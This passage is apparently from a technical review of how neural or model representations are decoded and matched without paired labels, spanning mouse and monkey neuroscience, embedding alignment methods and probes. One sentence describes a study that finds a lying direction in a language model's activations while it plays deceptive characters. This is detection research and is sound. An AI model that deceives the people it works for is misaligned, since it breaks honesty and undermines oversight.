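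This is a good reason to start with the neural activity, because an experimenter who plotted each neuron against location, as is usual for the hippocampus, could easily have missed the trajectory phase. But the recordings yielded only a line, and the researchers had to compare it with the film to find out what it corresponded to. Even then, the neurons could equally be tracking how close the mouse is to a reward rather than trajectory phase, since on this track a mouse that has covered more of a run is always closer to its next drink. As with the red apples, separating the two would take a different experiment, such as one with water in the middle of the track.

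A line might also reflect the track more than the brain, because a mouse that can only move along a narrow strip will probably produce a line in any brain region that follows its movements. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the structure in such recordings reflects what the animal did, and they looked for a case in which the structure could not have come from behaviour.

### Rings, holes and doughnuts

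Head-direction cells fire when an animal's head points in a particular direction. Rubin and colleagues analysed published recordings from two areas of the mouse brain that contain many of these cells. The mice had been foraging in an open enclosure that did not force their movements into a simple shape, but the neural activity formed a ring. The ring was connected and one-dimensional, with a single hole, as expected for a variable that returns to its starting point after a full turn.

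The ring was still there during REM sleep, although the mice were not looking around. The researchers derived tuning curves from the sleep data alone and used them to decode the same mice's head direction when awake. They could recover the direction only up to rotation by any angle and reflection, which are the symmetries of a ring. Chaudhuri and colleagues, in *The intrinsic attractor manifold and population dynamics of a canonical cognitive circuit across waking and sleep* (2019), also found the ring during both waking and REM sleep.

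*Cell Groups Reveal Structure of Stimulus Space* (2008), by Carina Curto and Vladimir Itskov, explains mathematically why neural activity alone can reveal the shape of a space. The observer in their argument sees place cells fire but does not know where the animal is or which location each cell prefers. Suppose four cells cover a square corridor around a courtyard. Cells whose areas overlap sometimes fire together, so cell 1 fires with cell 2, 2 with 3, 3 with 4, and 4 with 1, but 1 never fires with 3, nor 2 with 4. If we draw a dot for each cell and a line between cells that fire together, we get a loop, which shows that the corridor goes around something. In an open room, more cells would cover the middle, and groups of three or more firing together would fill in the loop.

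Curto and Itskov used simulated place cells to detect holes in an environment and reconstruct a map of it, though not its overall scale. The method assumes that each cell fires in one compact area. A cell that fired in two distant places would connect them on the map and could create a loop where none exists.

Grid cells severely violate that assumption. These neurons, in the entorhinal cortex next to the hippocampus, each fire at many locations arranged in a regular triangular pattern across the floor. When an animal walks far enough in one direction, a group of grid cells with the same spacing returns to its original state, and the same happens in a second direction. A surface that closes up on itself in two directions is a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and Rubin and colleagues predicted that grid-cell activity would have this shape.

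In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* (2022), Gardner and colleagues found the torus in rats both awake and asleep. However, they had first used the animals' movements to identify groups of grid cells. An observer with a mixed recording would have to find those groups without knowing the animals' positions. The torus also gives position only within one repeat of the grid pattern, because the same neural state recurs at many places on the floor.

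### A map of gaze

The ring and torus results concern overall shape. For observers who may also want to recover distances, Sereno, Sereno and Lehky (2014), in *Recovering stimulus locations using populations of eye-position modulated neurons*, used a method that doesn't require knowing what any neuron responds to most strongly. Two macaques looked at a target that appeared at one of eight positions around a circle. The direction of their eyes changed with the target, but the image on the retina stayed the same.

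For each gaze direction, the researchers listed the firing rates of all the neurons. They defined the distance between two lists as 1 − r, where r is the correlation between them. Eight directions give 28 distances. The researchers then used multidimensional scaling to place eight points, one for each direction, on a flat map so that the distances between them match these 28 as closely as possible.

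The points from neurons in the lateral intraparietal cortex, an area associated with spatial vision, reproduced the true layout of eye positions fairly accurately. Those from the anterior inferotemporal cortex, better known for recognising objects, formed a distorted map, though neighbouring directions mostly stayed neighbours. The points are in arbitrary units, so the researchers scaled and aligned them with the real eye positions before measuring the error.

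Sereno and colleagues call the method intrinsic because the decoder needs no label for any neuron, but the method still relied on labels for the trials. The researchers recorded the neurons one at a time, so they had to know when the monkey was looking up to assemble a list of firing rates for "looking up". They kept only neurons whose firing varied significantly with gaze. They also fitted a smooth surface to each neuron's responses across the known eye positions and took the firing rates from that surface. Smoothing makes the responses at neighbouring positions more alike, which could have created some of the order in the final map. The experiment shows that these neurons jointly carry a map of gaze, but an observer who didn't know where the monkey was looking would have had much less information.

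### Using the statistics of movement

None of these methods can orient a perfectly symmetrical structure. Knowing how often different things happen may provide the missing information, just as knowing that cats were ten times as common as dogs would have helped in the tied example. In 2017, Eva Dyer, Konrad Kording and colleagues used this idea to decode arm movements with a method called distribution alignment decoding.

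Researchers normally build a movement decoder by recording neurons and movements at the same time, which is impossible with a paralysed patient. According to Lerner (2017), in *Researchers Use WWII Code-breaking Techniques to Interpret Brain Data*, Kording compared the usual procedure to a "known plaintext attack", in which a codebreaker has both the secret message and its translation. Dyer's team wanted to decode movement using only the neural recordings (the secret message) and a general knowledge of how monkeys move. The data came from several hundred neurons in the motor cortex of three macaques. The monkeys reached for targets around a central point or, in another task, pushed against a device that measured force.

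The method first reduces the neural activity to a cloud of points in a few dimensions. Typical movements, which need not come from the same session, form a second cloud. The algorithm rotates the neural cloud in many different ways, treats each result as a possible set of decoded movements, and keeps the rotation that makes the two clouds most alike. It measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

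D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log₂ (P(v) / Q(v)),

where P(v) is how often the decoder outputs a movement v and Q(v) is how often that movement typically occurs. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

Suppose that 50% of typical movements go up, 30% go right and 20% go down. A decoder that produces the same proportions has a divergence of 0. One that confuses up with down will produce 20% up, 30% right and 50% down, so its divergence is

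0.2 log₂(0.2/0.5) + 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.3) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.40 bits.

The algorithm can reject the second decoder without using movements matched to the recording. Like Shannon's codebreaker, it depends on redundancy. If up, right and down were equally common, swapping up and down would leave the proportions unchanged, so the algorithm could not detect the error from them.

Dyer's team found that under some conditions the method performed as well as an ordinary decoder trained on matched movements, and in a few cases better. But in a standard reaching task with eight evenly spaced targets, each used equally often, the distribution of movements looks the same after any of eight rotations, with or without a reflection. As a result, 16 decoders fit equally well, which leaves 4 bits of ambiguity.

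Dyer's team therefore left out some of the reach directions so that the problem had a unique answer. Removing any one or two of the eight leaves a set that still matches its mirror image, but removing three is enough if the gaps between them are unequal. For instance, if the directions are numbered 1 to 8 around the circle and 1, 2 and 4 are left out, only one rotation fits. A decoder for everyday use would instead need natural movements to be distributed asymmetrically enough, which is plausible but is a separate question.

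In *Hierarchical Optimal Transport for Multimodal Distribution Alignment*, Lee, Dabagia and colleagues (2019) tested how much asymmetry is necessary. Their method groups the neural activity into clusters, one for each reach direction, and compares the clusters' shapes and overall arrangement. Its accuracy stayed above 70% with as few as eight samples per cluster, whereas Dyer's method quickly lost accuracy as samples became scarce.

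When the monkeys' data contained only two directions, the arrangement of the clusters could not show which cluster matched which direction, because swapping two points leaves their arrangement unchanged. The method worked consistently only if the two clusters had clearly different shapes. With three directions, the arrangement could be enough, but some symmetrical cases still required distinctive cluster shapes or a few labels. Lee and colleagues also proved that evenly spaced clusters are the worst case for their approach.

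### When behaviour changes

Dabagia, Kording and Dyer (2022), in *Comparing high-dimensional neural recordings by aligning their low-dimensional latent representations*, describe distribution alignment as "nearly unsupervised". The method still requires the animal to have done similar things in similar proportions across recordings. If the similarities are too few or too imprecise, the alignment problem has no well-defined solution.

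An alternative is to align how activity changes over time. This can work even if an animal spends its time differently between sessions, as long as one state still leads to another in the same way. By contrast, distribution alignment does not require the states to occur in the same sequence. When the distributions alone are too ambiguous, Dabagia and colleagues recommend using any extra information available, such as a few neurons that appear in both recordings.

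These methods can help keep a brain–computer interface working as the recorded neurons change. *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* (2023) reports tests of two algorithms that aligned later recordings from monkeys with the original ones without new labels. Both greatly improved an old decoder, but in most cases it still did worse than one recalibrated with fresh labels, particularly after a long gap, possibly because the monkeys had changed how they performed the task. A hand can reach the same place with a different wrist angle and different muscles, and alignment cannot supply those muscle patterns if they were absent from the original data.

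Kording hoped to extend the idea to language by transforming a locked-in patient's brain activity until the output looked like sentences. In 2017 he thought this should be possible within a decade. Language has far more statistical structure than arm movements, which should help, but there are also far more decoders to try. Lerner quotes Kording as calling the computation "a hard computer science problem" even for movement.

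### Reading one brain with the help of another

If several brains organise their activity in the same way, the observer can use one as a reference system for the others. Rubin and colleagues matched the network states of two mice by each state's place in the overall structure. They then took a state from the first mouse, found its counterpart in the second, and looked up where the second mouse had been when it was in that state. This gave an accurate estimate of the first mouse's position. The method also worked for head direction, and for hippocampal recordings of the same mouse on different days, although only 41–64% of the active cells were the same.

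This experiment required labels for the second mouse but not the first, and both mice had run on the same kind of track. The matching also left the symmetry of the structure unresolved. Rubin and colleagues expect the approach to become less reliable in complex tasks, where animals may adopt different strategies and so develop different internal structures.

Safaie, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour*, found close similarities between individuals in a larger set of motor recordings, but used more information to align them. They compared three monkeys reaching for eight targets, using PCA to reduce each recording to ten dimensions. They then applied canonical correlation analysis, which finds weighted sums of one animal's signals that rise and fall with weighted sums of another's. This method requires paired data, so the researchers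 used behaviour to match moments across animals, lining up reaches to the same target.

After alignment, the correlations between different monkeys were nearly as high as those between two sets of trials from the same monkey. A decoder trained on one monkey could predict another's hand movements almost as well as one trained on that second monkey, but the transferred decoder performed poorly without alignment. Before a monkey moved, the researchers could also predict which target it was planning to reach for.

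*From monkeys to humans* (2023) reports a similar result for muscle activity. Decoders transferred between monkeys explained 53% of the variance on average, compared with 55% for decoders transferred between sessions of the same monkey.

Safaie and colleagues checked whether their alignment was so flexible that it could make almost any two recordings look alike. Correlations were much lower when they aligned randomly chosen stretches of behaviour or compared one monkey doing two related tasks. They also trained artificial networks to produce nearly identical movements by different internal means. These aligned less well too, so similar behaviour was not enough to produce a good match, though it was necessary. In a less structured task, the researchers sorted reaches into up to 29 types by starting point and direction, and the match between monkeys deteriorated when they shuffled the types.

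In *Invariant inter-subject relational structures in high order human visual cortex*, Lipman, Grossman and colleagues (2025) examined what stays the same from one person's visual cortex to another's. They recorded from electrodes that surgeons had placed in the brains of 19 patients to investigate epilepsy, while the patients looked at pictures of faces, houses, tools and other things.

The researchers compared three models of how two people's brain activity might be related. In the first, a given picture produces the same pattern across matched electrodes in both brains. In the second, the patterns differ but the angles between them stay the same, so a rotation turns one person's set into the other's. In the third, converting one set into the other takes a more general linear transformation, which can also stretch the patterns. They fitted each model on some of the pictures and tested it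 on the rest, and the rotation model was the most consistent across people.

This supports the idea that relations among visual states are more alike between people than the states themselves. It is weaker evidence against the general linear model. A rotation is one kind of linear transformation, so the general model can always fit the training pictures at least as well. It may have done worse on new pictures partly because it had too many adjustable numbers for the available data. Lipman and colleagues also knew which picture each patient was looking at, so the study shows that the relations match when the items are already paired. Other researchers have begun to use brain scans to test the harder question of whether an algorithm could discover the pairing.

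The word "unsupervised" can be misleading in this literature. In *Data-driven ANN-based visual decoding enables unsupervised functional alignment*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to reconstruct videos from the activity of 140 recording sites in monkeys' brains. Like most systems that rebuild images from brain activity, the network learned from recordings paired with what the animals had seen, but the researchers did not give it the function of each brain region.

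Zhang and colleagues then set the input from one region at a time to zero. Removing area V4 did the most harm to the reconstruction of shapes, and removing area MT strongly affected the direction of motion, as expected from these areas' known functions. The network had learned where the useful information was without being told. But the researchers could describe the damage as a loss of "shape" or "motion" only because they could compare the output with the original videos.

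### Fixing the orientation and finding the name

Once an observer has recovered the form of a variable, one or two moments of known behaviour may be enough to orient it, whereas an ordinary decoder may need labels for thousands of moments. A line has two possible orientations, and knowing the animal's position at one moment is usually enough to choose between them. A ring divided into steps of 10 degrees has 36 rotations, each of which can run clockwise or anticlockwise, which makes 72 possible readings, or about 6.2 bits of ambiguity. Knowing the head direction at one moment leaves only the choice between clockwise and anticlockwise. A second known direction resolves that too, unless it is the same as the first or exactly opposite.

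These few labels are enough only if the observer already knows what the ring represents. A ring could also represent the hue of a light, the time of day or the phase of an animal's stride. In the head-direction experiments, the researchers had chosen brain areas known to contain head-direction cells, and they had measurements of the head to compare with the ring. An observer who had measured only the animal's stride would have found no match. Rubin and colleagues accept that some internal variables may correspond to nothing outside the animal. An observer could then map the shape of these variables and follow their changes, but would have no external measurement from which to name them.

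## Matching two models' representations without paired examples

An observer who has no outside measurement can still compare a system's structure with that of another system whose states are already labeled. Rubin and colleagues did this with mice, but on a straight track, which has few distinct positions. Artificial networks allow a much richer test because researchers can record as many states as they like from models that different groups trained on different data, and can check every match afterwards.

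The method began with translation. By the early 2010s, programs could represent each word of a language as a vector, called an embedding, by learning which words tend to occur near each other. English and Spanish embeddings trained separately don't share a coordinate system, but by 2013 researchers had noticed that the two sets of points have nearly the same shape, so rotating one set brings "cat" close to "gato" and "dog" close to "perro".

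In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2018), Alexis Conneau and colleagues looked for the rotation without a dictionary. They trained two programs against each other. One rotated the vectors of the first language, and the other, called a discriminator, was trained to distinguish the rotated vectors from real vectors of the second language. When the discriminator can't tell them apart, the two sets of vectors overlap, and each word's nearest neighbour in the other language is probably its translation. Conneau's team used these word pairs to refine the rotation. Dyer's team used much the same idea when they rotated neural activity until it resembled typical arm reaches.

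Words are easier to match than sentences or photographs. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) points out that languages have limited vocabularies that largely overlap in meaning, so most words have a counterpart. Methods for matching words can also use word frequencies or spellings that two languages share. Nobody can list all possible sentences or photographs, and two collections of them may have no items in common.

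### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Minyoung Huh and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to expect matching to work more widely. It proposes that as networks become more capable, their representations converge toward a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. If both kinds of data reflect the same world, both networks should learn that cats are more like dogs than like aeroplanes.

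Their main evidence came from pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the 10 most similar pictures according to a vision model, and the 10 captions most similar to its own caption according to a language model. They then counted how many of those 10 pictures had captions among the 10 the language model picked. This overlap tended to be larger for more capable models.

To calculate the overlap, though, one has to know which caption belongs to which picture. The overlap shows that two structures are similar once someone has paired them, but not whether an observer could find the pairing. The colour experiments of Kawakita and colleagues showed that these are separate questions.

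### Why matching is hard

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tested this with pictures and words. For each class in standard collections of labelled photographs, they averaged a vision model's embeddings of all the photographs and a language model's embeddings of several phrases naming the class. They then tried to match the image averages to the phrase averages using only the distances within each set.

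This is the three-state matching from the start of this report on a larger scale. If X(i, j) is the distance between picture classes i and j, and Y contains the distances between names, the task is to find the pairing π that minimises

Σᵢ Σⱼ (X(i, j) − Y(π(i), π(j)))².

Mathematicians call this a quadratic assignment problem. In an ordinary assignment problem, such as giving jobs to workers, each pairing has a fixed score, and computers can quickly find the best overall assignment even for thousands of items. Here, the score for pairing a class with "cat" depends on which classes are paired with "dog" and every other name. No known method solves all such problems efficiently.

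Two sets of N items can be paired one-to-one in N! ways, so trying every pairing, as Lässig did with the ten digits, works only for small sets. Twenty items have 2.4 × 10¹⁸ pairings, which would take 77 years to check at a billion a second, and 40 items have about 8 × 10⁴⁷.

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers show that a pairing with close to the lowest possible mismatch is often much less accurate than the best pairing. For one vision model and one language model, a random pairing of ten classes had an average mismatch of 1.81, while the best pairing had a mismatch of 0.32 and named every class correctly. A standard fast method reduced the mismatch to 0.55 but named only 38% of the classes correctly. An observer could therefore pair the classes wrongly because the search stopped too early, even though the distances determine the correct pairing.

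Their own search method found the best pairing, and proved it was the best, for up to 40 classes. With ten everyday classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, most vision models beat the 10% accuracy expected by chance. The most accurate were DINOv2 models, which learn from images without captions. One of them reached 80% on a set of very small photographs and 100% on a sharper set of the same ten classes.

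Accuracy was also high for some larger sets of classes, but the researchers had used the true pairing to select classes whose distances agreed. An observer without the pairing would not know which classes to include.

The researchers also used the class labels when they averaged the photographs. In a stricter test, they let an algorithm sort unlabelled photographs into ten clusters and matched the cluster centres to the ten names. The best combination of models labelled 51.1% of the photographs correctly. The observer still knew the number of classes and their names.

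### Untrained networks

In the same study, Schnaus and colleagues started from the correct pairing of pictures and captions and shuffled a growing share of it. The measured similarity between the vision and language models fell steadily, as it should if related items have similar distances in both. However, they report that it also fell steadily when they used a vision network with random starting weights or just the raw pixels, which complicates the interpretation.

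Their explanation is that photographs of related things often look alike in simple ways. Pictures of farm animals, for example, tend to contain a lot of green. A random network roughly preserves the distances between the images it receives, so similarities among the pixels survive in its activations. Random networks had lower similarity scores than trained ones, so training evidently added to the similarity.

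This test measured only similarity under shuffling, so it did not show that an observer could match an untrained network to a language model. But it does mean that similar distances don't prove a vision network has learned concepts, since some of the structure was already in the photographs. As with the red apples, an observer might match a state to the word "cow" when the state represents only a green background. A random baseline helps here by showing how much of a match the inputs alone can explain.

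### Translating between text models

Matching is easier when both models process the same kind of data. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has stolen a database of text embeddings but has neither the texts nor access to the model that produced the embeddings. The attacker has a different embedding model and knows that the texts are in English. The paper's method, vec2vec, translates the stolen embeddings into the space of the attacker's model.

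Like Conneau's method, vec2vec trains a translator against discriminators. The discriminators alone are not enough, because a translator could produce a realistic set of vectors while matching every text to the wrong one. Jha and colleagues therefore add three requirements. First, a vector mapped into the shared space and back to its own model's space should return to where it started. Second, so should a vector translated into the other model's space and back. Third, translation should preserve the similarities between vectors. In one test, removing either the second or the third requirement reduced the results to roughly chance.

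For each pair of models, the researchers trained vec2vec on one model's vectors for a million short passages and the other model's vectors for a million different passages. They then translated vectors for new passages from one model to the other and found which of 8,192 candidate vectors from the second model was closest to each translation. The closest candidate was the vector for the same passage between 82% and 100% of the time. For some closely related models, the original vectors were already similar enough to match without translation. A separate program could recover some information from the translated vectors for as many as 80% of a sample of 50 company emails, though a single correct name or topic could count as a success.

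Performance dropped on unfamiliar material. On medical records, accuracy ranged from 1% to 100% depending on the models. For translation to and from CLIP, a model trained on images with their captions, accuracy ranged from near zero to 72%.

The training was also unreliable. With two unrelated models, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy within a fixed amount of training, and the main results come from the best of several runs. An observer with no paired examples would need some other way to recognise the best run.

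Dar replaced the adversarial training with a simpler procedure that clusters the vectors, matches the clusters and fits a linear map. It runs on an ordinary CPU and usually succeeds on the same kind of text. The success of a linear map suggests that text models arrange sentences in nearly the same shape, and that the main difficulty was finding the rotation that aligns them.

### GeoWarP

In October 2026, Dominik Schnaus and a larger group extended Dar's approach to models of different media. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, call their method GeoWarP. It takes two collections of embeddings, such as one of photographs and one of captions for other photographs, and looks for a rotation that lays one over the other. (If the two spaces have different numbers of dimensions, the rotation places the smaller inside the larger.)

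If xᵢ is the embedding of photograph i and yⱼ that of caption j, the aim is to minimise

Σᵢ Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ ‖W xᵢ − yⱼ‖²,

where W is the rotation and Tᵢⱼ specifies which photograph goes with which caption. Both are unknown, but each is easy to find given the other. If we know the pairs, a standard formula gives the best rotation. If we know the rotation, finding the best pairs is an ordinary assignment problem, since each possible pair has a fixed cost. GeoWarP therefore alternates between them, using the current rotation to guess the pairs and the guessed pairs to improve the rotation.

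This works only if the first rotation is roughly right. Many photographs will then land near suitable captions, and the next rotation will be better. If the first rotation is badly wrong, the guessed pairs will be wrong too, and fitting a new rotation to them will preserve the error.

To find a starting point, GeoWarP uses much broader groups:

1. It draws up to 10,000 photographs and 10,000 captions at random and sorts each set into 30 clusters. One cluster might contain street scenes and another food.
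2. It matches the 30 photograph clusters to the 30 caption clusters by comparing the similarities within each set. This is a quadratic assignment problem, but one small enough to solve well.
3. It repeats both steps 30 times with new random samples and averages the results, so that a few bad matches do little harm.
4. It uses the average to make a first guess at which individual photographs and captions belong together, and calculates a rotation from those guesses.

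It then runs 100 rounds of the alternating procedure, each on a new random sample. In the researchers' tests, the quality of the cluster matching mattered more than any other design choice.

The tests of GeoWarP covered seven vision models and three language models. The photographs came from one half of a large captioned collection and the captions from the other half, so the method never received a photograph together with its own caption. The result was then scored on 40,504 new photographs with known captions. The score is the fraction of wrong captions that were closer to a photograph than the right one, averaged over all the photographs. It is 0 for a perfect match and 0.5 for a random one.

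| Method | Average score | Wrong captions closer than the right one, out of 40,503 |
|---|---|---|
| Random matching | 0.5 | about 20,250 |
| GeoWarP, photographs and captions from different collections | 0.236 | about 9,560 |
| Dar's method | 0.223 | about 9,030 |
| GeoWarP, same collection | 0.154 | about 6,240 |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million pairs | 0.0006 | about 24 |

A score of 0.154 is far better than chance but too low for finding one particular caption. GeoWarP does recover the general subject. When the researchers used its output to sort photographs into ten everyday classes, it was right 47.4% of the time on average. With the two models that had achieved 37.3% in the 2025 clustering test, it reached 69.1%, although GeoWarP had not been fitted to those photographs.

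The test with different collections checks whether a method depends on both sides having the same mixture of subjects, as two halves of one collection do. GeoWarP still did much better than chance when the captions came from a different collection, though both collections consisted of everyday photographs or descriptions of them. Most text does not describe visible scenes, and Schnaus and colleagues expect such text to be harder to match.

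Søgaard claims that a learner could line up a space of words with a space of perceptions without paired examples. Given these results, this is evidently possible for broad categories of visible things, but it has not worked for precise meanings.

### What a paired example is worth

Schnaus and colleagues also gave between 0 and 1,000 correctly captioned photographs to GeoWarP and to seven other methods designed to work with few such pairs. Six of the seven needed between 100 and 500 pairs to equal what GeoWarP achieved with none, and the seventh did not equal it with any number tested.

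This suggests that the assumption that the two models arrange things similarly, together with tens of thousands of unpaired examples, was as useful as a few hundred paired examples. But the estimate comes from only one combination of models, which happened to match unusually well. In a separate test of the same two models, GeoWarP scored about 0.020 without pairs, compared with the average of 0.154. For a typical combination, fewer paired examples would presumably be enough to equal GeoWarP's result without pairs.

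A few pairs still helped a lot, even with the shared structure. With 20 pairs, GeoWarP matched or beat five of the seven other methods when those methods had 1,000. With 100 pairs, its error was less than a third of the best competitor's, but with 1,000, a simple rotation fitted to the pairs was almost as good. Enough pairs determine the rotation alone, so the assumption about structure then adds little.

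### Knowing whether a match has worked

GeoWarP always produces a rotation, even for two systems that have nothing in common. Schnaus and colleagues applied it to many kinds of scientific data. It did well at aligning brain scans from different people looking at photographs, with a score of 0.033. It performed no better than chance at matching magnetic recordings of brain activity to text, or at matching images of tissue to medical scans of the same patients.

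The similarity between each pair of systems largely explained these differences. The researchers measured it with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two tables of pairwise similarities and equals 1 when they match perfectly. Across the scientific data, CKA accounted for 69% of the variation in how well GeoWarP performed.

Calculating CKA requires knowing which items correspond. Schnaus and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably tell from unpaired data alone whether two systems are similar enough to match. An observer with no pairs could therefore get a complete set of labels for a brain recording and be unable to tell that they were meaningless.

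Checking a match takes far fewer pairs than learning one. Suppose the observer has ten known pairs and keeps them out of the matching. If the match is worthless, each pair's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average will usually be near 0.5. The average would be 0.154 or lower by luck only about once in 48,000 attempts. Even with five pairs, the chance would be only about one in 440.

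### The dispute over what converges

If the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is right, matching should become easier as models improve. Researchers disagree about how much of the evidence for the hypothesis is real.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found two ways in which larger models can appear more similar without being so. One arises because larger models' activation vectors usually have more dimensions. When the number of dimensions, d, is large relative to the number of items, n, CKA gives a high score even to unrelated data. The expected score grows roughly in proportion to d/n. The standard comparison used 1,024 items, and some models had eight times as many dimensions.

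Larger models also tend to have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons and two 40-layer models give 1,600, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance with larger models.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairing between pictures and captions many times and repeat the whole analysis each time, including the search for the best layers. This shows what scores arise by chance. If s is the real score and τ is the level that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is

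(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if chance alone often produces 0.5.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 combinations of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The overlap between nearest neighbours, which Huh and colleagues had emphasised, kept a correlation of about 0.85. Its chance level depends on the number of neighbours, not on the length of the vectors, and is about 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,024 items. They conclude that models increasingly agree about which items are close to each other, but not about the distances between them or the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

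*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) replied that this comparison changed two things at once. The neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper separates these differences by using a global measure that ignores exact distances. This measure connects all the items in each model into a minimum spanning tree, the network with the shortest total length, and counts the links that both trees contain. This overlap also grew with model size after calibration.

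You and colleagues then required the lengths of the shared links to agree as well. When they gave about 91% credit to a link whose length differed by 10%, the tree measure kept 83% of its original value. When they gave such a link about 39% credit, the measure kept 35%. The local measure fell almost as fast, and both measures grew less with model size as the requirement became stricter. They conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, and much less on exact distances.

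Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) answered both papers in October in *From Plato to Aristotle*. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and about 88% of the links the two trees shared were of this kind, so the supposedly global measure mostly duplicated a local one. They also found that the calibration used by Gröger and colleagues can remove a real trend, because the chance level of the highest score over all layers varies from model to model. When they compared fixed layers instead, in the middle or at the end, the calibrated CKA still rose with the size of the language model. They consider global convergence still an open question.

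Part of the disagreement is about what counts as local. Koepke and colleagues reported in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that neighbour overlap collapses in larger collections, and concluded that models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues point out that the test becomes stricter in a larger collection, because the 10 nearest items are closer together. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%. In the collection used to score GeoWarP, the nearest 1% would be about 400 photographs, a fairly broad category. This may be why one group describes the shared structure as local while GeoWarP's developers describe it as coarse.

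For matching two particular models, their current similarity matters more than the trend with size. The finding about distances also matters more than that trend, because a rotation preserves every distance exactly. If two models represent the same things as related but place them at different distances, no rotation can match them perfectly. More unpaired data would not fix this. A more flexible map might, but it would also have more ways to fit wrongly.

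### Where the names come from

GeoWarP can attach the word "kitchen" to a group of activations in a vision model because people can read the captions on the other side of the match. The attacker in the vec2vec study can interpret stolen vectors because they can use the second model to embed any text they choose. As with Lässig's reference networks, the names come from the side people already understand. An observer who perfectly matched two unfamiliar systems would learn only which patterns correspond.

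An observer who understands one model well can use it to name only those things in the other that both models represent. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers give the example of "freedom of speech", which a language model can represent but which no particular kind of photograph shows. A vision model may also distinguish textures that nobody has named. A method that assigns every item a partner will still match these items to something, and the observer will need labels from the system itself to discover the mistake.

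## Probes trained on labelled examples

If a researcher knows what text went into a language model when each internal state occurred, a small decoder called a probe can learn from examples which states go with which label. The researcher then doesn't need to match one structure to another. Neuroscientists decode brain recordings in much the same way.

### How a linear probe works

The most common kind is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. To tell whether a sentence is in the past or the present tense, it calculates

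p(past | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights with one for each number in h, and b is an offset. Training adjusts w and b so that the correct labels get high probabilities, and leaves the network itself unchanged. The researcher then tests the probe on sentences it has not seen.

Suppose a layer produces only two numbers. Two past-tense sentences give the activations (3, 1) and (2, 2), and two present-tense sentences give (1, 1) and (0, 2). A simple way to choose w is to subtract the present-tense average, (0.5, 1.5), from the past-tense average, (2.5, 1.5), which gives (2, 0). Setting b to −3 puts the boundary halfway between the averages. If a new sentence gives (2, 5), then w·h + b = 4 + 0 − 3 = 1, and the probability of past tense is 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 0.73.

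An observer with the same four activations but no labels could see that they vary most in the first number. Nothing would connect that number with tense, or show which end was the past. The labels supply a list of concepts to consider, a name for the direction and its sign. If we swapped the labels, the same subtraction would give (−2, 0). Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, use this kind of subtraction to look for lying. They average a model's activations while it plays deceptive characters, subtract the average for honest characters, and get the sign from which group they called deceptive. (Researchers have also searched for a truth direction without labels, as the next section explains.)

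Some decoders also use information about how common each answer is. Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding*, warn that the output then mixes this information with information from the neurons. If a rat spends 90% of its time at one end of a track, a decoder that uses this fact can be right 90% of the time even if the recording is useless.

### Control tasks

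A probe can also do well by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that assign one of 45 parts of speech to each word, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify words from their activations could memorise the part of speech for each one.

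To measure how much a probe memorises, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. "Cat", for example, might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. ELMo, the model being probed, could not have learned these tags, so any accuracy above chance had to come from the probe memorising them. They call this a control task, and they define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

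| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on real tags, but it was far better at memorising randomly assigned tags. Selectivity, the difference between a probe's accuracy on real and random tags, could also change a conclusion about the network. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be higher on the first layer simply because that layer makes the word easier to identify.

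The right control for a probe depends on what shortcuts the probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help it when copied into another run. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels did clearly better than probes trained on the shuffled ones.

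### How much information a layer can hold

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that there is no real difference between a probe that learns the task and one that finds the information in the activations. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T|R),

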